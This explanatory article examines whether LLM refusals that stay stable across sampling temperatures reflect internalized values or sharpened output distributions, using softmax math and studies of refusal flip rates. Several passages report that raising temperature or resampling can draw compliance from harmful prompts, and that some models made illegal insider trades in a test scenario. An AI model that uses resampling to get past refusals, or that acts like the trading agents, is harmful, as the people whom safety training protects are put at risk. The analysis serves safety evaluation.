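# Refusal that stays stable across sampling temperatures: internalized values or sharpened output distributions?

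## Temperature, refusal and the three explanations

A large language model writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each piece, so a model gives nearly the same answer every time at a low temperature and more varied answers at a high one. Companies train the models behind chat assistants to refuse some requests, such as requests for bomb-making instructions. Some models refuse harmful requests about as often at high temperature as at low, and people disagree about why. One explanation is that the refusal reflects a value the model holds. Another is that training has left so little variation in the model's outputs that added randomness barely changes them, in which case a steady refusal is no better evidence of a value than a steady answer to "What is two plus two?"

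### How temperature works

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed list of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands long. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, describes the loop that produces a reply. The model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token on the list, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities. A decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Under controlled conditions the same text always yields the same scores, so only the pick can be random in this loop.

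Temperature, written T, enters through the softmax. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the scores by T first widens the gaps between them when T is below 1 and narrows the gaps when T is above 1. Suppose a model is about to reply to a harmful request and only three opening tokens are possible, with scores of 4, 2 and 1:

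| Opening token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| "Well" | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| "Sure" | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |
| Entropy (bits) | | 0.15 | 0.76 | 1.31 |

Between T = 1 and T = 2, "Sure" becomes more than three times as likely, but "Sorry" remains the most likely token. "Sorry" would remain the most likely at any temperature, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the scores with this property. As T approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Software that accepts a temperature of exactly 0 usually switches to greedy decoding, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero.

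The last row of the table gives the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, which measures how spread out a distribution is, in bits if the logarithm is base 2. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and for three tokens it reaches its maximum of about 1.58 bits when they are equally likely. *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) sets out the standard result that the softmax is the only distribution that maximizes the average score plus T times the entropy. Temperature therefore determines how much weight entropy gets relative to the average score.

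For a single choice, entropy never falls as temperature rises. For a whole text it can, because decoders apply the temperature to each token separately. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token model whose total entropy falls over part of the range as the temperature rises. One opening token leads to a nearly certain second token and the other to something close to a coin toss, and raising the temperature shifts probability toward the opening with the nearly certain continuation. Refusals plausibly have some of this structure, since little doubt remains about how a reply continues after "Sorry, I can't". The effect of temperature on a whole reply therefore does not follow directly from its effect on the first token.

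### Base models, post-training and refusal

A base model is a model that has been pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Given a harmful request, it continues the text as some document might, with an answer, a refusal or a second question. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training raises the probability of replies that raters prefer, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, as a method for changing a model's probability distributions so that its outputs fit desirable answers better.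 The other stages also change the probabilities of outputs, so a high probability of refusal after post-training is expected under any account of refusal.

A refusal is a reply that declines the request, and the refusal rate is the share of responses to a set of prompts that are refusals. The boundary is not always clear, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) uses a second language model to sort replies into refusals, full compliance and a middle category for limited information with caveats. On 876 harmful prompts, the refusal rates of four small open models ranged from 78.5% for Google's Gemma 3 12B to 92.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. These rates are averages, so a model with a rate of 90% might always refuse nine prompts in ten and always answer the tenth, or it might refuse every prompt nine times out of ten. Temperature could change the refusal rate much more in the second case.

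### The inference from stability to values

The argument that stable refusal reflects values runs roughly as follows. Whether a request is harmful does not depend on the sampling temperature. If the tendency to refuse were shallow or accidental, the model would refuse less often at higher temperatures. The refusal rate does not change, so something firmer must lie behind it, and "value" is the natural name for that.

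Few papers state this explicitly for refusal, but work on moral judgment comes close. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) put moral dilemmas to 15 models at a temperature of 0.5 and found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements. It treated that consistency as the condition for having elicited the preference "encoded in each model". *SaGE* (2024) found that the consistency of models' moral answers did not depend on temperature and called consistency an intrinsic property of the model, though the tested models mostly lacked it. *GYROval* (2026) compared temperature 0 with the vendors' recommended settings in eleven models and found no significant difference in their measured cultural values. It drew the narrower conclusion that temperature hardly matters when comparing models with each other, which seems to us the best supported of the three claims.

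In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) test a case closer to refusal, in which a model working as a trading agent has the chance to trade on inside information. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 samples at each. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B had violation rates indistinguishable from zero at every temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of samples at T = 0 and in 53.3% at T = 0.6, and Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Models therefore differ in how stable their refusals are across temperatures, but this difference alone doesn't show that the three stable models hold a value that DeepSeek and Qwen lack.

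Libert and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They ran 27,000 further trials on the same three models, changing the names, formatting and wording, and again saw no violations. They think two interpretations remain open. The models may have robust moral dispositions, or their training may have taught them to recognize this particular published scenario and decline it. The trials could not distinguish between these interpretations because every variant kept the scenario's underlying structure.

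A tendency resists temperature whenever the gap in scores is large, whatever produced the gap, so the argument is weak where it assumes that a shallow tendency would fade as temperature rises. If the score of "Sorry" in the table were 12 instead of 4, its probability would be 99.99% at T = 1 and still 98.9% at T = 2. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, puts the objection most bluntly, saying that preference training makes the temperature setting useless because the distribution is the same at all temperatures. Taken literally, this is too strong, because any finite gap narrows as T rises. DeepSeek's tenfold increase happened in a post-trained model at ordinary settings, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) starts from the observation that high-temperature sampling can weaken refusals. But the objection doesn't depend on the literal claim. If post-training has concentrated a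 model's outputs in general, its answers will be steady on many subjects, including ones that don't involve values.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models predict which emoji belonged to a tweet, five times per tweet at a temperature of 0.2. They compared how often a model repeated its most frequent answer with how often that answer was correct. Consistency exceeded accuracy by 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3 and by 0.39 for GPT-4o. Some of the consistency surely comes from the low temperature, but the models often repeated wrong answers, so repetition was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found that the value preferences a reader could infer agreed more closely across ten long answers sampled at T = 0.9 after alignment training than before it. Training may have given the models firmer preferences, or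 it may have reduced the variety of everything they write.

### What "value" means here

The word "values" invites a debate about whether language models have minds. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether these models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The question about refusal doesn't require settling that. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which we may ascribe to a system because its behavior makes sense in those terms, while leaving open whether it has real beliefs and desires. We can ascribe values to a model in the same way.

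Zhang and colleagues define a model's values as the latent and stable preference structure that its subjective judgments reflect across contexts. Because stability is part of this definition, evidence of stability partly satisfies it automatically. *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, uses observable patterns to identify values, which it defines as any normative considerations that appear to influence a response. This definition is more useful here because it focuses on what the response depends on.

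Libert and colleagues make dependence precise by defining a coherent policy as a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays the same while the morally relevant features stay the same, and responds when they change. By this standard, a model holds the value relevant to a refusal to the extent that the harm in a request determines whether it refuses. The model should still refuse a harmful request when the wording or temperature changes, but should stop refusing when the harm is removed. This standard does not require consciousness, and a model could meet it for poisons but fail it for fraud.

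A temperature sweep tests one small part of the requirement to stay the same and no part of the requirement to respond. The scoring system that Libert and colleagues use for their scenarios shows how much this leaves out. An agent that always declines to act would get full marks for stability under paraphrase and for decisiveness, their measure of how far verdicts are from a coin flip. But their tests also include cases in which everyone involved agrees on the right option, half of them calling for action and half for restraint. The agent would get half of these right, which is chance level and scores zero. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, it would also be zero.

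### Three explanations of a stable refusal

One possibility is uniform sharpening, in which post-training raises all of a model's probabilities to the same power and rescales them to add up to one. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature. For example, squaring the T = 1 column of the table and rescaling gives the T = 0.5 column. On this account, the base model already ranked refusal first, and post-training made a likely refusal nearly certain. If post-training had in effect multiplied every score by four, a sweep from 0 to 1 on the finished assistant would cover only the range from 0 to 0.25 on the base model, so a flat curve would be unsurprising. Sampling the assistant at T = 4 would restore the base model's token probabilities. But sharpening cannot turn compliance into refusal, because it only makes the base model's most probable next step more certain. Where that step was to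 comply, refusal requires tilting, which is training that raises the probability of some outputs relative to others.

Tilting can produce a trained response pattern, meaning that the model has learned to react strongly to certain kinds of input by refusing, regardless of the reasons for refusal. The training examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and the model may learn to react to a set of words, a topic or the outline of a well-known test. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program but help with a bomb when the request is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Larsen's exploratory analysis offers weak evidence for this. Prompts with words such as "hack", "bomb" or "kill" drew somewhat steadier decisions, with a correlation of 0.18. We put little weight on this result because those words also tend to appear in plainly harmful requests, so an internalized value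 would produce the same correlation. It is generally hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in their 2026 proposals for testing moral competence, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes.

Value-based refusal may result from the same training and the same tilting. Its distinguishing feature is that it follows the harm in a request across wordings and settings, and changes when the reasons for refusing change. At ordinary temperatures, it can give the same flat curve as a trained response pattern with an equally large gap in scores.

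The explanations can all be true of the same model. Post-training may both tilt a model toward refusal and sharpen its outputs, and the refusals may follow harm closely in one domain but react to keywords in another. There is also no sharp line between a pattern and a value under the behavioral definition, because a learned reaction fine-grained enough to follow harm through every rewording, and to stop whenever the harm was absent, would count as a value.

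For the same reason, low entropy is not evidence against internalized values. A pharmacist who will not sell opioids without a prescription gives the same answer to everyone who asks, but this consistency does not suggest that she has no reasons. The evidence for her reasons is that she fills the order when a customer brings a valid prescription.

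## How the probability of refusing depends on temperature

Suppose that a model facing a harmful request can only refuse or comply. The gap between the scores of these two options then determines its refusal rate at every temperature. Real models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, and the simple case fails in ways that matter for real temperature sweeps. But it still shows why a refusal rate that stays flat across temperatures reveals little about its cause. The worked examples below are invented unless they name a study.

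### Two outcomes

Let a be the score for refusing and b the score for complying. The softmax gives

P(refuse) = exp(a/T) / (exp(a/T) + exp(b/T))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(a/T), and writing g for a − b, gives

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))

The log-odds gap g is the natural logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying, both at T = 1. A gap of 6 makes refusing about 403 times as likely as complying. Sampling at temperature T divides the gap by T, so at T = 2 refusing is about 20 times as likely as complying, and the refusal rate falls from 99.75% to 95.3%.

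| Gap g | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | >99.99% | >99.99% | 99.75% |
| 6 | >99.99% | 99.75% | 95.3% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| −1 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 37.8% |

La Rosa (2026) notes in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the default temperatures of model vendors and inference software cluster between 0.6 and 1.0. Over that range, the refusal rate for a gap of 6 changes by about a quarter of a percentage point. Equal gaps give the same curve of refusal rate against temperature, whatever produced the gaps. In the last row, the refusal rate rises with temperature because raising the temperature moves the probabilities of any two options toward 50%.

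A temperature sweep helps measure how large the gap is. At T = 1, a model with a gap of 6 and a model with a gap of 12 both refuse almost every time, and there is a 78% chance that a hundred samples from the first would all be refusals. At T = 4, their refusal rates are 81.8% and 95.3%, a difference large enough to detect with a few hundred samples.

### Sharpening and tilting

Post-training can change the gap in two ways, which a simple equation separates:

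g_post = κ·g_base + s

Here g_base is the base model's gap and g_post the gap after post-training. The factor κ (kappa) stands for uniform sharpening, and s for tilting toward refusal. The training stages that produce assistants can contribute to both terms. Consider one model that post-training only sharpened and another that it only tilted:

| | Base model, T = 1 | Assistant, T = 1 | Assistant, T = 2.5 |
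|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpened: g_base = 2, κ = 2.5, s = 0 | 88.1% | 99.3% | 88.1% |
| Tilted: g_base = −1, κ = 1, s = 7 | 26.9% | 99.75% | 91.7% |

At ordinary temperatures, the two assistants refuse with almost the same probability. They differ somewhat at T = 2.5, but only because their final gaps are 5 and 6. If the first base model had started with a gap of 2.4, sharpening would have raised it to 6 as well, and the two curves would coincide at every temperature. A temperature sweep therefore shows g_post but not how much of it came from κ and how much from s.

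Sampling at T = 2.5 exactly cancels a κ of 2.5, and researchers have measured a correction of about that size on a real assistant. At this temperature, the first assistant returns to its base model's refusal rate of 88%. The second stays at 92%, far above its base model's 27%, but detecting this difference requires measuring the base model.

Because κ is positive, it cannot change the sign of a gap. In the two-outcome case, then, only tilting can make refusal the more likely outcome where the base model was more likely to comply. For example, sharpening a base gap of −1 by a factor of 2.5 gives −2.5, which lowers the refusal rate from 27% to 8%.

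### Comparing a base model with its assistant

One prompt is not enough to find κ and s, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. A base gap of 1 and a final gap of 6 fit κ = 6 with s = 0, κ = 1 with s = 5, and every solution in between. If κ and s are the same for a group of prompts, plotting the final gaps against the base gaps gives a straight line with slope κ and intercept s. For example, if base gaps of −1 and 2 become final gaps of 2.5 and 10, then κ = 2.5 and s = 5. Harmful and harmless requests would need separate lines, because refusal training is meant to give them different values of s.

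Greedy decoding offers a cruder test, because a base model and a copy of it sharpened token by token would give the same responses. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares three small base models with their chat versions on 100 harmful instructions under greedy decoding. It counts responses as refusals if they open with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Token-level sharpening could explain at most 48 of those 90 percentage points, and tilting is the natural candidate to explain the other 42.

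The 48% is surprising because *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) states flatly that base models do not refuse harmful requests, although it finds that their internal activations already separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If base models never refused, every refusal by an assistant would require tilting.

Both percentages are uncertain, because a base model's refusal rate depends heavily on how the prompt frames the conversation. A commenter on the post reported that the base model Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests with a bare "User" and "Assistant" template, but refused all of them, often by claiming incompetence, when an introduction described a "helpful, detailed, and polite" assistant. The post also did not use the same template for all of its base and chat models. Two of the three base models date from after the release of ChatGPT,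 so their pretraining text may contain ChatGPT's refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, does not have this problem and still refused about half the requests.

Repeated sampling would give finer estimates than greedy decoding, since it detects refusals that a base model produces only occasionally. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to compare base models with their reinforcement-learning-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, counting a problem as solved if any of k samples was correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. The trained models' reasoning paths already lay within the base models' distributions. This fits both sharpening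 and tilting, since both can work by making existing outputs more common.

### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

The greedy test does not cover sharpening that raises the probability of each complete response to a power and rescales once, over all possible responses. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call the result the power distribution and prove that low-temperature sampling does not produce it. Lowering the temperature raises the next-token probabilities to a power and rescales them at every step. *Power-SMC* (2026) attributes the difference to this per-token rescaling.

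For refusal the difference can be large. Suppose a base model opens with "Sorry" 40% of the time and always continues with the same stock refusal. The other 60% of the time it opens with "Sure" and gives one of ten equally likely answers, so each answer has an overall probability of 6%. The refusal rate then depends on what the power applies to:

| Power | Equivalent temperature | Applied to each token | Applied to whole responses |
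|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 45.0% | 20.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30.8% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.5% | 99.5% |

Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.4² = 0.16 for refusing and 0.6² = 0.36 for complying, which favors complying. Squaring the response probabilities gives 0.16 for refusing and 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for complying, which favors refusing. According to Karan and Du, the power distribution generally favors tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low temperature favors tokens with many unlikely ones. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that the power distribution equals the low-temperature distribution multiplied by a factor that depends on how likely the continuations are. In the example, that factor is 1 for "Sorry" and 0.1 for "Sure", so the 0.36 for "Sure" becomes 0.036.

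So the rule that κ cannot turn complying into refusing does not always hold when whole responses are sharpened. Such sharpening never changes which of two responses is more likely. But when compliance consists of many different answers and refusal of one stock sentence, it can make a model that usually complies refuse nearly always, with no reward for refusing. It can also change the greedy opening from "Sure" to "Sorry", so it could have caused the 42 points in the LessWrong comparison, whereas token-level sharpening could not.

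Real refusals are repetitive enough for the example to be relevant. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 greedy refusals on one set of harmful prompts began with "I'm sorry, but I". Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* how far this effect can go when good outputs are varied. If a paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad outputs, then a perfectly trained model's single most probable output is a bad one. They also found that the base model LLaMA-7B's most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts.

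Experiments can test whether post-training sharpens whole responses. Karan and Du sampled approximately from the power distribution of base models and, without any training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Running the same sampler on harmful requests would show how much sharpening alone can raise the refusal rate. If it raised a base model's rate from 48% to 90%, the case for tilting would be much weaker.

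### What an average refusal rate hides

The formula applies to one prompt, but studies usually report an average over hundreds, and that average can stay constant across temperatures even when the refusal rate on every prompt changes. Suppose half the prompts have a gap of +1 and half have a gap of −1. At T = 0.5, the model refuses the first group 88% of the time and the second 12%. At T = 2, it refuses them 62% and 38% of the time. The average is 50% at every temperature because the changes in the two groups cancel out. But the chance that two samples on the same prompt disagree rises from 21% at T = 0.5 to 47% at T = 2.

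Larsen's four models show a milder form of this. Between T = 0 and T = 1, the share of prompts whose label changed across random seeds rose from 5–12% to 12–24%, depending on the model. The average rate of compliance did not rise steadily with temperature. The formula predicts no label changes at T = 0, where decoding is greedy. Small numerical differences between runs are a likely cause of the changes observed there.

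Averages can also understate the chance that a model will eventually comply when someone repeats a request. If a model refuses each request 95% of the time, the chance of at least one non-refusal in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This assumes that every prompt carries the same risk. If all the failures came from the 5% of prompts that the model never refuses, only those 5% would yield a non-refusal in ten attempts.

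Measured behavior lies between these extremes. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* took the prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten responses to each at T = 1. Pooled over three datasets, about 94.5% of the samples were coherent refusals. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 43% of prompts would have had at least one sample that wasn't a coherent refusal, but only 17% had a coherent non-refusal. Incoherent samples may account for part of the difference, but most of it seems to arise because failures cluster on a minority of prompts with small gaps.

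### The tail of unlikely tokens

Two outcomes are a poor model of high temperatures, because a real model always has a long list of tokens that it almost never uses. Suppose that one token begins a refusal and 100,000 others each score 20 lower. With N alternatives at a distance d below the refusal token,

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + N·exp(−d/T))

The refusal token has a probability of 99.98% at T = 1, 86% at T = 1.5, and only about 18% at T = 2. The two-outcome formula predicts 98.6% at T = 2. It fails because the combined log-odds gap is d/T − ln N, and raising the temperature shrinks the first term while the second stays at about 11.5. Above T = 1.74, the tail as a whole is more likely than the refusal.

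The 82% at T = 2 would consist mainly of nonsense rather than compliance, because most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense as the start of a reply. The risk of sampling such a token also recurs at every step. If each token of a refusal has an 86% chance of staying out of the tail, a run of ten tokens has about a 22% chance of doing so. A study that labels every response without an apology as compliance would therefore report a collapse of refusal when the model had stopped producing coherent language.

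La Rosa observed such collapses in tests unrelated to harm. Between T = 0.7 and T = 1.3, six of thirteen open models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. In those six models, the share of responses that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of wrong answers did not rise. Post-training affected the loss, which was 38 points for Llama-3.1-8B but 19 for Hermes-3-8B, a different post-training of the same base model. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B did not collapse at T = 1.3 but did at higher temperatures of up to 2.

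A sample can depart from the most probable tokens and still be a refusal. On prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that 43% of samples at T = 2 diverged from the greedy opening within four tokens, and about half of those still opened with a recognizable refusal, worded differently. A refusal rate adds up the probabilities of all such openings, so it can vary less with temperature than the probability of any one of them.

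### Truncation sampling

Truncation sampling deals with the tail by discarding improbable tokens before each draw. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to p. Min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability, so that, as *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) explains, it is strict when the model is confident and lenient when it isn't. Applied after a temperature of 2 to the example with 100,000 alternatives, they have very different effects:

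| Method | Refusal rate at T = 2 |
|---|---|
| No truncation | 18% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 20% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 99.8% |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 100% |

Top-p hardly helps when it is applied after temperature, because the refusal token has only 18% of the probability and about 88,000 tail tokens are kept to reach the required 90%. If top-p were applied before temperature, the refusal token would have 99.98% and be the only token kept. The order also matters for min-p, but not for top-k, because temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

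Top-p alone can fail to prevent degenerate text at high temperatures. With top-p of 0.9 as the only truncation, *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that Llama-3.1-8B produced degenerate text in 70.5% of responses at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2, and its main experiments used a different sampler for that model. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) tested a more extreme case, the prompt "The capital of France is" at T = 5. All the other truncation methods it compared admitted noise tokens alongside "Paris", while its own method, designed to be independent of temperature, did not. In La Rosa's tests, the best sampler for each fragile model restored accuracy at T = 1.3 to within six points of its level at 0.7. Truncation did not help models that had lost no accuracy.

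Truncation makes high-temperature sweeps possible, but it can also flatten the results. In the two-outcome model with a gap of 6, complying is only 4.98% as likely as refusing at T = 2. That is just under a min-p threshold of 5%, so the sampler discards compliance. The refusal rate is therefore exactly 100% at every temperature up to 2.003, then drops abruptly to 95.2%. A sweep that stopped at T = 2 would show a flat line, although without truncation the refusal rate would have fallen to 95.3% by then.

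Truncation may explain part of the stability measured in Qwen2.5-7B, which ran with top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20. If every prompt had the same gap and sampling were not truncated, a refusal rate of 94.5% at T = 1 would imply about 80.5% at T = 2, but the measured rate was 90.9%. With top-p of 0.8 applied after the temperature, a two-outcome prompt with a gap above 2.8 would always produce a refusal at T = 2. Differences between prompts would also make the average refusal rate change less, since temperature has little effect on prompts with large gaps. Repeating the sweep without truncation could separate the two effects, but only at temperatures where the model still writes coherent text.

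## How stable refusal is at ordinary temperatures

The argument that stable refusal reflects internalized values relies on refusal rates changing little with temperature. In most tested models, average refusal rates do change little between T = 0 and T = 1, a range that includes most default settings. Responses to individual prompts are less stable. In small open models, about one in five harmful prompts gets conflicting responses when submitted five times at T = 1.

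### Four open models, prompt by prompt

That figure comes from the October 2026 version of Larsen's paper, which has the most detailed prompt-level measurements. Larsen took 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful prompts, and gave each one to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the sequence of random draws), for a total of 70,080 responses. Larsen switched off top-p and top-k, so truncation could not reduce the differences between temperatures, as it may have done in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every response as refusing, partly complying or complying.

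A prompt flips at a given temperature if its five responses do not all get the same label. These are the flip rates:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| T = 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| T = 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| T = 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Llama and Gemma start at almost the same rate, but Llama's more than quadruples while Gemma's stays below 13%. Qwen3's rate hardly changes above T = 0.3. Over all 20 responses, 18.4% of prompts flip for Gemma and 26% to 28% for the other three models.

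Larsen also computes a stability index, the share of a prompt's responses that carry its most common label. Averaged over the four models, the index at a single temperature falls from 0.977 at T = 0 to 0.942 at T = 1, where about 6% of responses differ from their prompt's most common label. Among the prompts that flipped, an average of about 1.5 responses out of five differ from that label at T = 0 and at T = 1. Raising the temperature made more prompts flip, but responses to the prompts that flipped were about equally consistent at both temperatures.

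The effect is small, but easy to detect with so many prompts (p < 0.001). Larsen measures its size with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the four temperatures have the same order of stability on every prompt and 0 if the order is random. W was only 0.038, partly because most prompts got the same label at every temperature, which left the temperatures tied.

Only 454 of the 3,504 model-prompt pairs (13%) produced any fully compliant responses in 20 attempts, but compliance was common within those pairs. Larsen calculates that the median one would need about two attempts to produce a fully compliant response. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found similar clustering in Qwen2.5-7B.

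Some of the flips are only between partial compliance and one of the other two labels. When Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, the flip rate over 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 17.8%, averaged over the models. Counting it as refusal lowered the rate to 11.4%, so on roughly one prompt in nine, a model complies fully in some responses but not in others. The other flips are all between refusing and partly complying.

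### Which requests get unstable answers

Larsen sorted the prompts into categories by keyword after running the experiment. The 15 prompts about self-harm had an average stability index of 0.990, and none fell below 0.8, Larsen's threshold for calling a prompt unstable. The 112 prompts that asked for copyrighted material averaged 0.568, and 89.3% of them were unstable. Compliance with the copyright requests was 45.9%. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones.

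The size of this contrast is uncertain. An instability rate of 89.3% among 112 prompts means 100 unstable prompts, but Larsen's comparison of the models implies only about 91 unstable prompts across all categories for Llama and 59 for Gemma. The category figures therefore seem to use different labels from the model comparison. The ranking of the categories is probably more reliable than the percentages.

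The ranking fits a value-based explanation and a trained response pattern equally well. A model whose refusals followed harm would be less consistent about song lyrics than about self-harm, because instructions for self-harm are plainly dangerous, while people disagree about whether reproducing lyrics harms anyone. A trained pattern would produce the same difference, because training examples about self-harm probably nearly all call for the same response, while requests to quote a text include many that are acceptable and some that the model should decline. Both explanations predict a large gap between the scores for refusing and complying on self-harm requests, and a small gap on lyrics requests.

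Larsen trained a simple classifier to predict unstable prompts from surface features such as word length, word count and the number of sensitive terms. It reached an AUC of 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The models could be reacting to these features, or copyright requests, which make up a large share of the unstable prompts, could be easy to recognize by their form.

Sampling changes many of a model's decisions about copyrighted text. This counts against the strong version of the sharpening account, in which post-training leaves too little variation for sampling to change decisions. A weaker version is still consistent with this, because when refusing and complying start out almost equally likely, sharpening leaves them almost equally likely.

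### Flips at a temperature of zero

Although greedy decoding involves no random draw, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts flipped at T = 0. Whatever causes these flips probably also contributes to the flip rates at higher temperatures in the table.

One cause is rounding. Computers store scores with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Software that serves a language model processes requests in batches, and the order can change with the batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one scores higher, and the text diverges from that point on. Larsen found that the five greedy responses to each prompt were identical, character for character, on 73.4% of prompts for Llama but only 17.6% for Qwen2.5.

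Changes in the output text seldom change whether the model refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* tested how batching affects refusals and found that only 17 of 63 apparent changes were genuine, a corrected rate of 0.16% over the full set. In a retest of 55 candidate cases, standard serving software reproduced 22 of the label changes, and a mode that makes the computation independent of the batch reproduced none.

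An extension of that study to 15 models tested what predicts how fragile a model's labels are. The best predictor it tested was how unstable the model's output was in general, with a correlation of 0.909. The type of alignment training had no detectable association with fragility. If the same held for temperature, steady refusal would largely reflect how steady a model's output is on any subject, as the sharpening account predicts. But rounding errors disturb scores far less than a change from T = 0 to T = 1 does, so applying the result to temperature is a guess.

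The judge is another source of flips. Larsen ran Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1, so it could give the same text different labels. This was rare for Llama, where only one of the 643 prompts with five identical responses got mixed labels. For Qwen2.5 it happened on 9 of 154 such prompts, or 5.8%. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at T = 0 did not come from the model. The true number could be much higher, since the judge alone would produce about 51 flips if the 5.8% rate held for all 876 prompts.

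Larsen could not run this check for Gemma or Qwen3. Judge noise that doesn't depend on temperature would help explain why Qwen3's flip rate starts at 12% and levels off so early, but without the check this is speculation. Llama's rise from 5.1% to 23.6% is the most trustworthy result in the table, because the noise in judging Llama's responses was low where Larsen could measure it.

The choice of judge also affects the refusal rate. Llama 3.1 70B labeled about 35,000 responses from two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. It counted 87.0% as refusals, while Claude counted 80.4%. When Larsen kept only the responses on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for these two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, which is still substantial. Removing labeling noise doesn't explain the whole drop, because the responses on which the judges disagreed are often borderline.

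### Average rates in other models

Studies of average refusal rates mostly find that temperature has little effect. SORRY-Bench, a 2024 refusal benchmark by Xie and colleagues, found little difference between greedy and sampled decoding. But other 2024 work, cited in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, found that some decoding settings made open models substantially less safe.

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested nine models from six families at six temperatures from 0 to 1. It also varied quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory, by comparing 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses. The average attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response, changed modestly with temperature.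 Decisions on individual prompts changed much more in the vulnerable models, with a flip rate of up to 53.0% at T = 1.

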